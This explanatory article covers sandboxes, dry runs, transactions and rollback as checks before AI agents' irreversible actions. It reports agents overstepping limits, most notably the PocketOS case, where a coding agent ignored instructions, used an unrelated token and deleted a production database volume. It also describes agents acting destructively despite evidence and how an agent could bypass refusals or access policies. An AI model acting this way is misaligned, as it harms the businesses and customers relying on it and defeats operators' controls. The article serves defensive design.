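# Sandboxes, dry runs and simulators as checks before an AI agent's irreversible actions

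## Why an agent needs a rehearsal before an irreversible action

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that run code, change a database, send a message or move money when the model requests it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The model only produces text. To delete a file, it writes a request naming the tool and the file, and a surrounding program, the *harness*, carries the request out. The harness also sets the conditions under which a request changes anything outside the model (Shi and DiFranzo, *When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026). A rehearsal can take place between the request and its effect.

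The *live system* is the real environment, where an action has its real effects. An action is *irreversible* if nobody can undo those effects, or if undoing them would be about as bad as the harm itself. A *rehearsal* is any way of learning the effects before they happen in the live system.

Most agent actions don't need a rehearsal. Anthropic had its model Claude classify about a million tool calls from outside developers, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls. The true share could be rather different, because Claude judged single calls out of context and programming made up nearly half of the traffic.

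### A clean-up that goes wrong

Suppose a subscription company asks an agent to remove customer accounts that have been inactive for two years. The agent has to delete the accounts' rows from the customer database, delete an old storage volume (a virtual disk at a cloud provider), refund any unused credit, and email the owners. About 1,200 accounts should match. But thousands of accounts imported from an older system have no last-login date, and the agent's query treats each blank as 1 January 1970, a common default in software. The query therefore matches 9,300 accounts, 8,100 of them wrongly.

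An agent can delete the wrong database rows with a valid query, and every tool will report success. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) calls this a silent failure, meaning that the action takes effect on the wrong target and raises no error. In one experiment, he wrote each of 640 edits to Python files in several formats, one of which locates the code by line number. Before applying the edits, he shifted the files by one line, as happens when someone adds a line higher up after the agent has read the file. The line-number edits landed in the wrong place without an error message in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never did this. If the code had moved out of reach, the edit failed, which an agent can recover from.

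Acting first and checking afterwards works when the check reveals the mistake and someone can still repair it. Both conditions are doubtful in the clean-up. Even if the company notices the mistake an hour later, when complaints start, it may no longer be able to repair the damage.

Deleted database rows can be recovered only if someone copied them first. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on shared data, therefore has each tool save what an undo will require immediately before it acts. Before dropping a database, for example, the tool dumps its structure and contents. With that copy, the company can perform a *rollback*, which returns the system to the state it had before the change. Deleting a storage volume is worse if the backups are on the same volume, because they are deleted too. The software company PocketOS had a volume deleted by accident.

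The company cannot roll back refunds or emails. It can only take a *compensating action*, one that offsets an earlier action, such as emailing an apology or asking customers to return the money. Some customers will already have moved to a competitor. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) puts such reactions in a class of their own, because the agent's software did not produce them and cannot compensate for them. The only control left is to decide beforehand whether outsiders will see the action.

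Agents' recovery tools also do poorly in public reports. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 reports of a recovery feature used in real work, across 38 harnesses and similar systems. The run recovered fully in 19 of the reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45; the other 10 were unclear. Rollback, the feature that matters most here, fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. One user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost his own unsaved work. None of the 38 systems offered compensation for effects that an agent had caused in outside systems. These numbers are not failure rates, because most of the reports come from public bug trackers, where people seldom write about features that worked. The reports still show that having an undo feature is a poor reason to skip a rehearsal.

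### Propose, rehearse, judge, act

The alternative is a loop with four steps.

1. **Propose.** The agent writes the deletion query, and the harness holds it back.
2. **Rehearse.** Some mechanism works out what the query would do. It reports 9,300 accounts, with a blank last-login date on 8,100 of them.
3. **Judge.** The agent, a program or a person compares that result with what the task called for.
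4. **Act, revise, ask or stop.** If the result fits, the harness runs the query. If it does not, the agent can change the query, and the changed query is a new proposal that needs its own rehearsal. It can ask a person, for example whether the company wants undated accounts to count as inactive. Or it can give up the action, which is the sensible course when no rehearsal is available and nobody answers.

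A rehearsal shows what the query does, but judging the result also requires knowing what the company intended. The figure of 9,300 is alarming only to someone who expected about 1,200. That expectation has to come from the instructions, last year's figures or a person who knows the customers.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a form of rehearsal in which the agent sees a forecast before it acts. The agent may then keep its action, modify it, choose another or ask for a new forecast. The live environment changes only when an action runs, so the agent can consider several actions before taking one. In one of the paper's set-ups, the agent decides whether to consult the forecast. In another, a guard intercepts the action and checks it. This arrangement is a *gate*, a rule outside the agent that blocks an action until it passes a check.

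One reason to require a rehearsal is that an agent may not question a destructive instruction. In one *AgentAbstain* (2026) test case, the instructions begin with archiving a copy of one file and escalate to permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried them out without asking any questions, and deleted the archive it had just made.

An agent also does not always use the evidence it has. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search result showed one reservation and a count of two matches. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 cancelled in more than half of their runs. Only 6 did when the search listed both reservations in full. Most of the agents could state the count correctly when asked about it separately, so they had registered it and cancelled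 anyway. The newest models in the study (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the second record and then never cancelled. But they cancelled in over 90% of runs when the search returned only the first match and gave no hint of another. An agent has to judge the result of a rehearsal just as it judges a search result, and it can fail in the same two ways. The result can omit the crucial fact, or the agent can read the fact and act anyway.

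A rehearsal can also be wrong. Its *fidelity* is how closely its results match what the live system would do. Low fidelity produces *false passes*, where an action passes the rehearsal but then fails or does harm, and *false alarms*, where an action that would have been fine is rejected. Even an accurate result becomes outdated if the live system changes between the rehearsal and the real action, which engineers call *drift*. For example, a customer on the list might log in at lunchtime and no longer be inactive. In the experiments of *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that received persistently misleading tool results could do even worse than the same agents with no results.

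### Why the agent's own confidence is no substitute

Asking the agent whether it is sure takes less work than a rehearsal, but is not a reliable substitute, because the oversight that caused a mistake can also affect the answer. An agent that overlooked the blank dates when it wrote the query has no reason to think of them when it rates the query.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured agents' overconfidence on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote a fix, and another copy inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked.

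| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The inspecting copy could read the code but could not run tests, so the figures show how good its judgement is without rehearsal. Telling the inspector to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence but did not remove it. These models date from around the turn of 2026, and later ones may well be better calibrated. Overconfidence also appeared in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026), where three small open models played a word-guessing game that scores every guess exactly and overstated their chance of a good guess by factors of 4.8 to 9.3.

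A more promising approach uses the model's internal activity instead of what it writes. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of small coding models at the moments when they chose an action. On command-line tasks, the classifier scored 0.81 for one model at separating eventual successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A calibrated score based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.63. The classifier is useful for deciding which actions to check more closely, but it only estimates how often similar actions succeed, so it would not identify a specific problem such as the blank dates in 8,100 accounts.

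A rehearsal's result comes from outside the agent, either from the database or tool itself or from a copy. The only partial exception is prediction by a learned model, whose result is a model's estimate. How useful that estimate is depends on whether it reflects information the agent lacks.

### Undoing an action and rehearsing it

People can easily confuse whether someone can undo an action with whether the agent can find out beforehand what the action will do.

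Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five Reversibility Classes in *Can You Undo It?* They argue that a state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, whoever is acting can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act | Read rows from a database |
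| R1, restorable | Write the recorded earlier state back | Act, then notify | Record a change in the version-control system Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Clear the list of changes that Git is about to record |
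| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation possible | Never without a person's authorization | Change rows through a tool that saves at once |

Databases can usually reverse changes, but the tool in the R4 example commits each change before it returns, so the researchers' later rollback command had nothing to undo. They could restore only the rows whose old values they had saved themselves. An action's class therefore depends on its setting, including the tool and the backups, and a saved copy can move a private change from R4 to R1. No backup does this for an email, because its recipients have read it. A job takes the class of its worst effect, so the whole account clean-up is R4 however well the company has backed up its database.

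The labels are provisional. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools, and when one of them reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft label in 75 cases and chose a stricter class in 67. Their recovery tests also found a hazard in R1. Restoring a whole file from a saved copy brought back the original but erased anything a colleague had added since the copy was saved.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that checks whether an action can be undone, without working out its full consequences. Using a handwritten table of which tool reverses which, the gate scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 by the weakest link in its undo sequence and refuses anything below 0.8. On a standard set of simulated customer-service tasks, it raised average scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. The gains were largest for weaker agents handling airline bookings,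 while stronger agents often did worse with it. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so the gate may have prevented damage that they do not show. But deleting the 1,200 accounts that should go is as irreversible as deleting the 8,100 that should stay, and only a rehearsal can distinguish the two.

The two questions combine in four ways:

- **An agent can rehearse and undo the action.** An edit to a private text file is the easy case: a preview displays the changed lines, and a saved copy restores the old ones.
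- **It can undo the action but not rehearse it.** Say an agent renames a customer category in an online service that has neither a preview nor a test account. It cannot see in advance what the new name will look like across the service, but it can put the old name back.
- **It can rehearse the action but not undo it.** Deleting database rows without a backup belongs here. Listing the rows first costs almost nothing, and after the deletion nothing brings them back.
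- **It can do neither.** An agent emails a settlement offer to the other party in a dispute. It cannot recall the offer, and it has no copy of the other party to try it on.

Many actions fall into more than one of these categories. The agent can check the recipients and wording of the clean-up emails in advance, which would expose the wrong list, but no check can show how the recipients will respond.

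### Four kinds of rehearsal

Rehearsals come in four kinds. A *preview*, or *dry run*, reports what the tool would do without doing it. A *provisional run* makes the change in the live system but leaves it pending, typically inside a *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together when committed or not at all. A *run in a copy* performs the action on a duplicate, either in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose contents should have no effect outside it, or in a *staging environment*, a standing copy of a production system for trying changes first. A *prediction* uses a *simulator* to estimate how the system would respond without running it. A simulator that has learned to predict the next state from the current state and an action is called a *world model*.

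For the customer database, the easiest of the four checks is enough, because a preview of the query shows the 9,300 records. The preview doesn't cover the storage volume, which may hold files belonging to accounts that were never on the list.

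## Dry runs and plans: previews computed by the tool itself

A cloud service or command-line tool usually handles a change in stages. It parses the request, checks the caller's permission, checks the request against its rules, works out what has to change, and then writes the change. A preview runs some of these stages and stops before the write. Because the preview runs the tool's own code, usually on current data from the live system, its result tends to be accurate for the stages that ran, but it doesn't cover the others. Tools stop at very different points, so an agent can't tell from the name "dry run" which stages a passing result covers.

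### Kubernetes runs every stage except storage

Kubernetes is a system for running software across a group of machines, called a *cluster*. People and programs change the cluster by sending requests to its API server, which stores a description of every object in it, such as a program or a storage volume. An early dry-run option in the command-line tool never contacted that server. It therefore skipped the server's validation and could not show how the server would fill in default values or merge the change with what was already there (Kubernetes, 2019).

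The server-side dry run fixes this. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it runs every stage of a normal request except storing the result. The server checks the caller's permission, merges the change, fills in defaults and validates the result. It also passes the request through *admission controllers*, plug-ins that can alter a request or reject it, for example because it exceeds a quota. The server then returns the object it would have stored, or the error that would have stopped it.

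Some admission controllers call *webhooks*, outside programs that an organisation has often written itself. Suppose a webhook adds a line to a billing system whenever someone creates a volume. If the dry run called it, the customer would be charged for a volume that was never created. Kubernetes therefore fails the dry run if the request would trigger a webhook with side effects. A webhook's author can avoid this by declaring that the webhook has no side effects, or that it suppresses them when a request is marked as a dry run. The Kubernetes design document *KEP-576* specifies a "Bad Request" error for webhooks that don't support dry runs. An agent could easily mistake that error for a rejection of its change, when it only means that no preview is available. The safeguard also depends on accurate declarations, because the API server cannot check what an outside program does.

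A successful dry run doesn't show everything the real request will do. The server generates some new values for each request, including unique identifiers and network addresses, so the real ones will probably differ from those in the preview. Programs called controllers also act on an object after the server has accepted the request. When someone deletes an object, the server records a deletion time, controllers clean up in any order, and then the object disappears. The dry run ends before the clean-up starts. Each request to change an object also covers only that object. If an agent previews a new section of the cluster and then a program inside it, the second preview can fail because the section doesn't exist yet, although the two real requests would succeed if sent in order.

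### Terraform compares what exists with what the user asked for

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, sets up cloud infrastructure from text files. The files, called the *configuration*, describe the servers, disks and databases that the user wants. Terraform also keeps its own record of the objects it manages, the *state*. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes three steps:

1. Terraform reads the real objects and brings its record up to date.
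2. It compares the configuration with that record.
3. It proposes the changes that would make the real objects match the configuration.

Suppose the configuration asks for a 100 GB disk, the record lists it at 50 GB, and a colleague has since enlarged it by hand to 80 GB. Terraform reads the disk's actual size in the first step and proposes an increase from 80 GB to 100 GB. A user can skip that step to save time, but Terraform then plans from the recorded 50 GB, and HashiCorp warns that such a plan may be incomplete or incorrect. If the user removes the disk from the configuration, the plan proposes to destroy it. A disk created without Terraform and never added to its record doesn't appear in the plan.

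Terraform cannot work out every value in advance. A cloud provider assigns a new server's identifier and public address only when it creates the server, so Terraform prints "known after apply" in their place. Objects that use these values can then become uncertain too. Spacelift's *Plan Shows Changes That Are Not Applied* describes a plan that listed four changes but resulted in only one, because the other objects turned out to need no change. The extra entries are harmless, but they make the plan harder to review.

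The user can save the plan to a file and have Terraform carry out that plan. If the user doesn't do this, HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again before applying it, since somebody may have changed the system in the meantime.

### Amazon's DryRun flag only checks permission

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual servers through EC2, whose request for deleting a storage volume accepts a flag called DryRun. According to AWS's *DeleteVolume* reference page, the flag checks whether the caller has the required permissions. EC2 returns an error either way, "DryRunOperation" if the caller has permission and "UnauthorizedOperation" if not. AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* recommends the flag to administrators for testing new access policies, and it works well for that purpose.

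The dry run is a poor rehearsal of a deletion, though, because it checks only permissions. In its list of error codes, AWS explains "DryRunOperation" by saying that the request "would have succeeded", but a real deletion also requires that the volume isn't attached to any server. The same flag does more in other Amazon services. For the encryption-key service KMS, AWS documents a dry run that also reports invalid parameters.

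### rsync lists the files

When the file-copying program rsync runs with its delete option, it removes every file from the destination that the source lacks, so pointing it at the wrong source can destroy a lot of data. The rsync manual advises doing a dry run first to see which files it would delete. The dry run's itemized list of changes should match the real run's exactly, and the manual treats a mismatch as a bug unless someone has tampered with the run or the operating system reports a failure, such as a full disk. The dry run can't detect a full disk because it doesn't send any file data.

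A preview that exactly matches the real run can still mislead someone who misunderstands how the tool compares files. By default, rsync looks for files whose size or modification time has changed, according to the manual page published by Arch Linux. If two files have the same size and time but different contents, rsync leaves them out of both the preview and the real copy, and a person could wrongly conclude from the preview that the files are identical.

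### What each preview covers

| Preview | Syntax | Permission | Policy | List of changes | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | Yes, by the server's rules | Yes | Yes, through admission controllers | One object, as the server would store it | Generated names and addresses; what controllers do afterwards |
| Terraform plan | Yes | Only to read existing objects | Not by itself | Objects to create, change, replace or destroy | Values known after apply; errors during the real run; anything outside Terraform's record |
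| EC2 DryRun | Not part of the documented check | Yes | Access policies only | None | Whether the deletion would work; the volume's contents and users |
| rsync dry run | Yes | Only to read the files | None | Each file to copy or delete | Full disks and other write errors; programs that need the files |

### Previewing the volume deletion

Suppose the old storage volume in the account clean-up is on EC2 and has two other users. A reporting server has it attached now, and a billing job attaches it for an hour on the first of each month.

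The agent sends the deletion with the DryRun flag and receives "DryRunOperation". It has learned only that it has permission to delete the volume. If it goes ahead, AWS refuses because the volume is still attached to the reporting server. The refusal is useful protection, but it comes from the real request and covers only servers that are using the volume at that moment. An agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle might detach the volume and try again. Neither response shows the billing job or the files on the volume.

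If the company manages the volume with Terraform, the plan shows one object to destroy, with its recorded size and name. The plan also includes the connection to the reporting server if Terraform manages that too. But if the billing job is a script outside Terraform, the plan does not show it.

On Kubernetes, the dry run shows whether the server would accept the deletion. Red Hat's *Unable to delete PVCs with finalizer "kubernetes.io/pvc-protection"* explains that Kubernetes postpones the removal of a volume claim (a program's request for storage) while a running program is connected to it. This doesn't protect the claim of a monthly job that isn't running. Whether the underlying disk is also deleted depends on a separate "reclaim policy". Kubernetes' *KEP-2644* proposes a fix for a flaw in which the order of deleting two related objects could determine whether the system followed that policy.

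The agent can find much of what the previews omit without changing anything. It can list the files on the volume, check when a program last wrote to them, and search the job schedules and configuration files for the volume's identifier. These checks would find the billing job if the schedule mentions the volume, but they would not show that an auditor asks for the files once a year.

### Why the tool layer has to enforce the preview

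If a company puts "always run a dry run before deleting anything" in the agent's prompt, the preview happens only when the model follows that instruction.

An accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, shows the weakness of written rules. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. While working in the staging environment, it hit a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the company's hosting provider, Railway, a single request to delete the volume, which held the live customer database.

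When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the volume. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. But Crane also reports that Railway's interface gave no warning that a service was using the volume, and he describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing".

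According to Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), users could already review staged changes before applying them, and the dashboard delayed volume deletions by 48 hours. But the agent called an older interface that deleted volumes immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

An enforced preview has to cover every path that the agent can use. For the volume deletion, the company could arrange it like this:

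1. The agent's own credentials allow it to read information about volumes but not to delete them.
2. The agent asks a planning tool to prepare the deletion. The tool runs the dry run, looks up the volume's users, and stores the result under a reference number.
3. The agent passes that number to a separate deletion tool, which holds the necessary credentials. The tool deletes only the volume in the stored plan, and refuses if the plan is missing or too old.

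The credentials have to be separate because the two cloud dry runs require the same permission as the real action. On Kubernetes, a caller who may preview a deletion may also carry it out, and EC2's dry-run flag checks whether the caller has permission for the real action. An agent that can run these previews with its own credentials can therefore perform the real action by leaving out the dry-run flag. Terraform's saved plans suit this separation because one program can create the plan file and another can apply it. Terraform's ordinary apply command also shows a plan and asks for approval, but an agent working in the terminal could type the approval itself.

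Access policies provide a second barrier. A company can let a user shut down servers in general but block this for any server with the label "production". AWS warns that the policy should also stop the user from changing those labels, because a user or agent with that right could remove one to get around the rule. An agent could also bypass the policy if it found a more powerful token, as the one at PocketOS did. Crane says the token's powers surprised him, while Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make the choice obvious.

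### Accurate previews that people and agents misread

The tool layer can make sure that a preview ran, but it can't make the agent or a reviewer understand it. They may not, partly because a Terraform plan for a large system can run to hundreds of lines. The plan ends with a summary such as "2 to add, 1 to change, 2 to destroy", which doesn't show whether the two resources to be destroyed are test servers or customer databases. Terraform can also report the outcome to a script as an exit code, where 2 means that the plan contains changes. A script that checks only this code would treat a new label and a deleted database alike.

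Agents can also miss the significance of a count. In the flight-booking experiment by Zhao and colleagues, far more agents stopped when shown a full listing than when shown a count. This suggests that previews should name the objects to be destroyed first, then list routine changes.

A short preview can be just as easy to misread if it doesn't make the effect of a change clear. Terraform marks an object with "-/+" when it must be replaced, for example because the user edited a property that cannot change on an existing object. KodeKloud, a training site, notes that the plan identifies which property forced the replacement. A reader may see only a small edit to that property when Terraform is about to destroy a disk and create a new, normally empty one. Terraform also hides passwords and other sensitive values in the plan, so a reviewer can see that a password will change but not whether the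 new one is correct.

An accurate preview for the storage volume could contain only a long identifier and the word "destroy". A more useful one would also show that a program last wrote to the volume this morning, that the billing job needs it on the first of the month, and that it holds invoices for customers who are still active. A program can collect the first two facts from logs and schedules. The third requires matching the files to the customer database, and if a language model does the matching or writes the summary, the reviewer should be able to open the list of files it is based on.

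## Provisional execution: transactions, branches and rollback

Unlike a dry run, a provisional run carries out the write, then holds the result until somebody commits it or rolls it back. The committed result is therefore the one the agent inspected, whereas after a dry run the harness has to run the action again and can get a different result.

### Deleting the accounts inside a transaction

Suppose the customer database runs on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. The agent opens a transaction, runs its deletion and looks at what is left:

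```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT count(*) FROM credits;     -- 41,000
DELETE FROM accounts
  WHERE COALESCE(last_login, '1970-01-01')
        < now() - interval '2 years';   -- DELETE 9300
SELECT count(*) FROM credits;     -- 33,400
ROLLBACK;
```

The mistake is that the COALESCE function replaces every blank login date with 1 January 1970. The database returns a count of 9,300 deleted rows, where the agent expected about 1,200. Those accounts are now missing from the customer table in the agent's session, but everybody else still sees them. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a transaction's changes are invisible to other sessions until it commits, and then all become visible at once. The last command discards the deletion.

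A preview of the query would also have shown the 9,300 accounts, but running the deletion in a transaction shows what else it removes. Many databases have *cascade* rules, under which deleting a row also deletes the rows in other tables that depend on it. Here the credits table, which stores each customer's unused balance, lost 7,600 rows although the query didn't include that table. The agent is supposed to refund those balances, and committing the deletion first would have erased the amounts. It therefore has to change the order of its steps as well as the query.

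The agent discovers this only if it looks in the right table. A harness can make detection more reliable by reading the dependencies from the database schema and counting the rows in every dependent table before and after a deletion.

The agent doesn't have to start again after each mistake. PostgreSQL lets it set a *savepoint* inside a transaction and later return to that point without losing earlier work. It could set one before the deletion, return to it after seeing the count of 9,300, exclude the blank dates, and delete again. If the new count is about 1,200 and the balances are safe, it can commit.

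All of this requires keeping one connection open across several tool calls. The tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested couldn't do this, because it committed every change immediately. The MySQL database also does so by default. Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4* calls this mode "autocommit" and explains that it makes each statement permanent unless the user first opens a transaction.

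### What a rollback leaves behind

Rollback restores the rows, but not everything that the transaction touched. For example, it doesn't restore a *sequence*, the counter that a database uses to number new records. PostgreSQL doesn't reuse numbers from a cancelled transaction, because other transactions would then have to wait for each new number. If the agent rehearses its refunds by adding 9,300 rows to a refunds table and then rolls back, the next real refund gets a number 9,300 higher than it otherwise would. That is harmless unless an accountant expects unbroken numbering. Resetting the counter is more serious, because the new value is visible to everyone immediately and survives the rollback, so an agent that does this during a rehearsal changes the live system.

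Some commands commit an open transaction without warning. MySQL's documentation lists dozens of them, including statements that create, alter, empty or drop a table, and those that create users or change their rights. Suppose the agent deletes the accounts in a transaction and then, before checking the count, empties an old log table. MySQL commits the deletion before it empties the log, so the agent's later ROLLBACK restores nothing and produces no error. MySQL also cannot nest transactions, so starting a second one commits the first. A helper script that starts its own transaction on the agent's connection would therefore commit the agent's work. Creating a temporary table doesn't commit the transaction, but the table remains after a rollback.

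PostgreSQL can roll back most changes to tables, including dropping them. A few commands, such as dropping a whole database, fail with an error if run inside a transaction. For a rehearsal, this is much better than a silent commit, because the agent gets the error before anything has changed. But the agent might then run the command again outside the transaction.

An open transaction also affects other people while it lasts. *How to work with PostgreSQL transactions*, a tutorial from EDB, which sells PostgreSQL software, shows a second session hanging until the first ends its transaction. The second session is waiting for a *lock*, which stops two transactions from changing the same rows at once. During the agent's rehearsal, the 9,300 customers could still read their data, but a login that records a new date would have to wait. A wait of a few milliseconds doesn't matter, but a language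 model may take ten seconds to consider the count, and a person asked for approval may take days.

The harness can avoid the wait by rolling back immediately and showing the reviewer the result. After approval, it runs the deletion in a new transaction and commits only if the list of deleted accounts matches the approved list. Comparing the lists is safer than comparing the totals, since the total stays the same if one account leaves the list and another joins it.

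A database rollback can't recall a request already sent to an outside service. If the agent requests a refund from the payment provider between the deletion and the rollback, the rollback undoes the deletion but not the refund. Engineers usually avoid this by writing the request into a table, often called an *outbox*, as part of the same transaction. A separate program sends the request only after the commit, and a rollback deletes any unsent requests with the transaction's other changes. The drawback is that the agent can't see before committing whether the provider would accept the refund.

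### Branches for files and running programs

Agents that write software mostly change files and start programs, and operating systems have no general rollback command for either. Copying the whole workspace before every risky step would work, but slowly. *Copy-on-write* is faster because the agent gets a view that shares the original files, and the system copies a file only when the agent first changes it.

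Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a file system called BranchFS on this principle. It works in three stages:

1. **Fork.** BranchFS creates one or more branches and makes the original folder read-only.
2. **Explore.** When the agent first edits a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch's own storage. When the agent deletes a file, BranchFS stores a marker that hides the original.
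3. **Commit or abort.** A commit applies the deletions and then the changed files to the parent folder. An abort throws away the branch's storage.

An agent can try several repairs in parallel branches. Once one branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others because their starting point no longer exists. Branches can also have their own branches. Each commits only to its immediate parent, so a change made two levels down needs two commits to reach the real folder.

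Under the first-commit rule, a bad repair can pass weak tests and be committed while a better one is still running. The accompanying software library therefore also offers a pattern that runs every candidate and commits the one with the highest score.

The overhead is small. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 KB of changes took 0.3 milliseconds, and committing 1 MB took 2.1. Reading a large file ran at 19% of normal speed in the ordinary mode and 82% in a mode that reads unmodified files directly. Wang and Zheng measured this on a single modest computer and didn't test agents at work. Copying whole files also suits source code better than databases, where changing one row in a 50 GB file would mean copying all 50 GB.

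Keeping the original read-only prevents conflicting changes the way a database lock does, by stopping everyone else from writing. That is fine for an agent's private workspace but not for a folder where customers upload documents.

BranchFS also fails to contain some effects. A symbolic link to an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real file, so an edit made through it may not be provisional. Aborting a branch does not undo network requests or messages to other programs. Wang and Zheng suggest holding these effects until the commit, much like the outbox, but have not built this. They also propose an operating-system command that would isolate each branch's processes and reliably stop them when the branch ends, but it is still only a design.

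*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that branches the running programs too. It duplicates a live *container*, an isolated environment holding a program and everything it needs, including its processes, memory, files and internal network. The copies share memory, and the system duplicates a 4 KB block only when one copy changes it. The system needs no administrator rights because it uses a substitute for the operating system's core that runs as an ordinary program.

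The tests used chip-design software, which loads gigabytes of data and starts slowly. For one design, saving a session and loading it into a second copy of the program took 86.5 seconds, while making a live copy took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.0 seconds. After doing some work, six separate sessions of the larger design used 62.4 GB of memory, while six live copies used 40.9 GB. The abstract gives memory savings of 31–72%, but the detailed measurements also include savings of 24%. In another test, ten rounds of repairs to a chip layout took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7. All the tests replayed fixed commands without a language model, so the time a model takes to think would make the overall speedup smaller.

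Guo and colleagues don't describe a step for merging a copy's changes back into the original. The agent continues in whichever copy turned out best. An idle copy can be paused or moved to disk, which makes it a convenient restore point. Unlike an open database transaction, it doesn't block anyone while a person decides.

### Rewinding the agent together with its files

An agent may not notice a mistake until many steps later, when both the files and its own conversation history contain the consequences. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves a *checkpoint*, a record of the conversation and workspace that the system can return to, every time the model makes a decision. The agent has one tool that lists earlier checkpoints and another that returns to one of them. Before returning, it must write itself a note about what went wrong.

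One test task for AgentRewind involved a library for reading astronomical image files. The agent had to repair the library, build a catalogue of images, and leave six deliberately broken files untouched. With a wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote the broken files with valid ones. An agent that couldn't return to an earlier state made new broken files, but it failed because their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 times. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the state just before it ran the catalogue program, which restored the original files and kept the repaired library. It then changed the setting and finished the task.

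Of 82 engineering tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it could only continue, 78.0% when it restarted with notes from its failures, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. Zhuang and colleagues built this benchmark, and many of its tasks include operations that the ordinary tools can't reverse, which favours an agent that can rewind. After each attempt, the agent also received feedback from a hidden checker on which requirement it had missed, and few real tasks come with such a checker. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind's gain over continuing was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

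The rewind covers only the workspace. It doesn't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Even inside the workspace, it leaves password and settings files as they are, so it can't restore a password file that the agent has overwritten. If the main folder is a Git repository, the rewind restores the files but leaves the commits in place.

### What the agent should remember afterwards

After a rollback, the agent needs to forget some things and keep others. Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of AgentRewind at a time and ran GPT-5.4 again on the same tasks:

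| What happens when the agent goes back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It restores files and conversation, and keeps a note | 87.8% |
| It restores only the files, and keeps a note | 65.9% |
| It never goes back | 62.2% |
| It restores files and conversation, but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| It restores only the conversation, and keeps a note | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback at all. If only the conversation is rolled back, it describes files that have since changed. If the files and conversation are both rolled back but no note of the mistake is kept, the agent can easily repeat it.

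A note can also mislead, since a statement that was true in the abandoned attempt may be false after the rollback. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, separate the two kinds of information. Their system keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts, and an analysis of why the last one failed. It takes the current state only from the restored checkpoint. Any observation that depended on an action since undone counts as history, and the agent has to check it again before relying on it. Applied to the account clean-up, the rule would sort the agent's notes like this:

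| Note from the abandoned attempt | After the rollback |
|---|---|
| "Deleting an account also deletes its credit balance" | Keep, because it describes how the database works |
| "The credits table has 33,400 rows" | Discard, because the rollback restored the other 7,600 |
| "The query failed because it treated blank dates as 1970" | Keep, as the reason for the failure |
| "8,100 of the matched accounts have no login date" | Keep, but count again before relying on it |
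| "I have emailed 40 customers" | Keep, because the emails are still out there |

The last note matters most for irreversible actions. A conversation restored to a point before the emails were sent has no record of them, so an agent that relies on it will send them again. The harness should therefore log every outside effect where rollbacks can't erase the record, instead of relying on the agent to note it.

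Yu and colleagues tested their system on household tasks in a text-based world, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. It had the highest average success rate with all three models they tried, 3 to 7 percentage points above the best alternative. On the science experiments with the DeepSeek-V3 model, an agent that neither kept the lessons nor rolled back reached 67.9%. Keeping the lessons alone raised this only to 70.5% and rolling back alone only to 69.4%, but doing both raised it to 76.8%.

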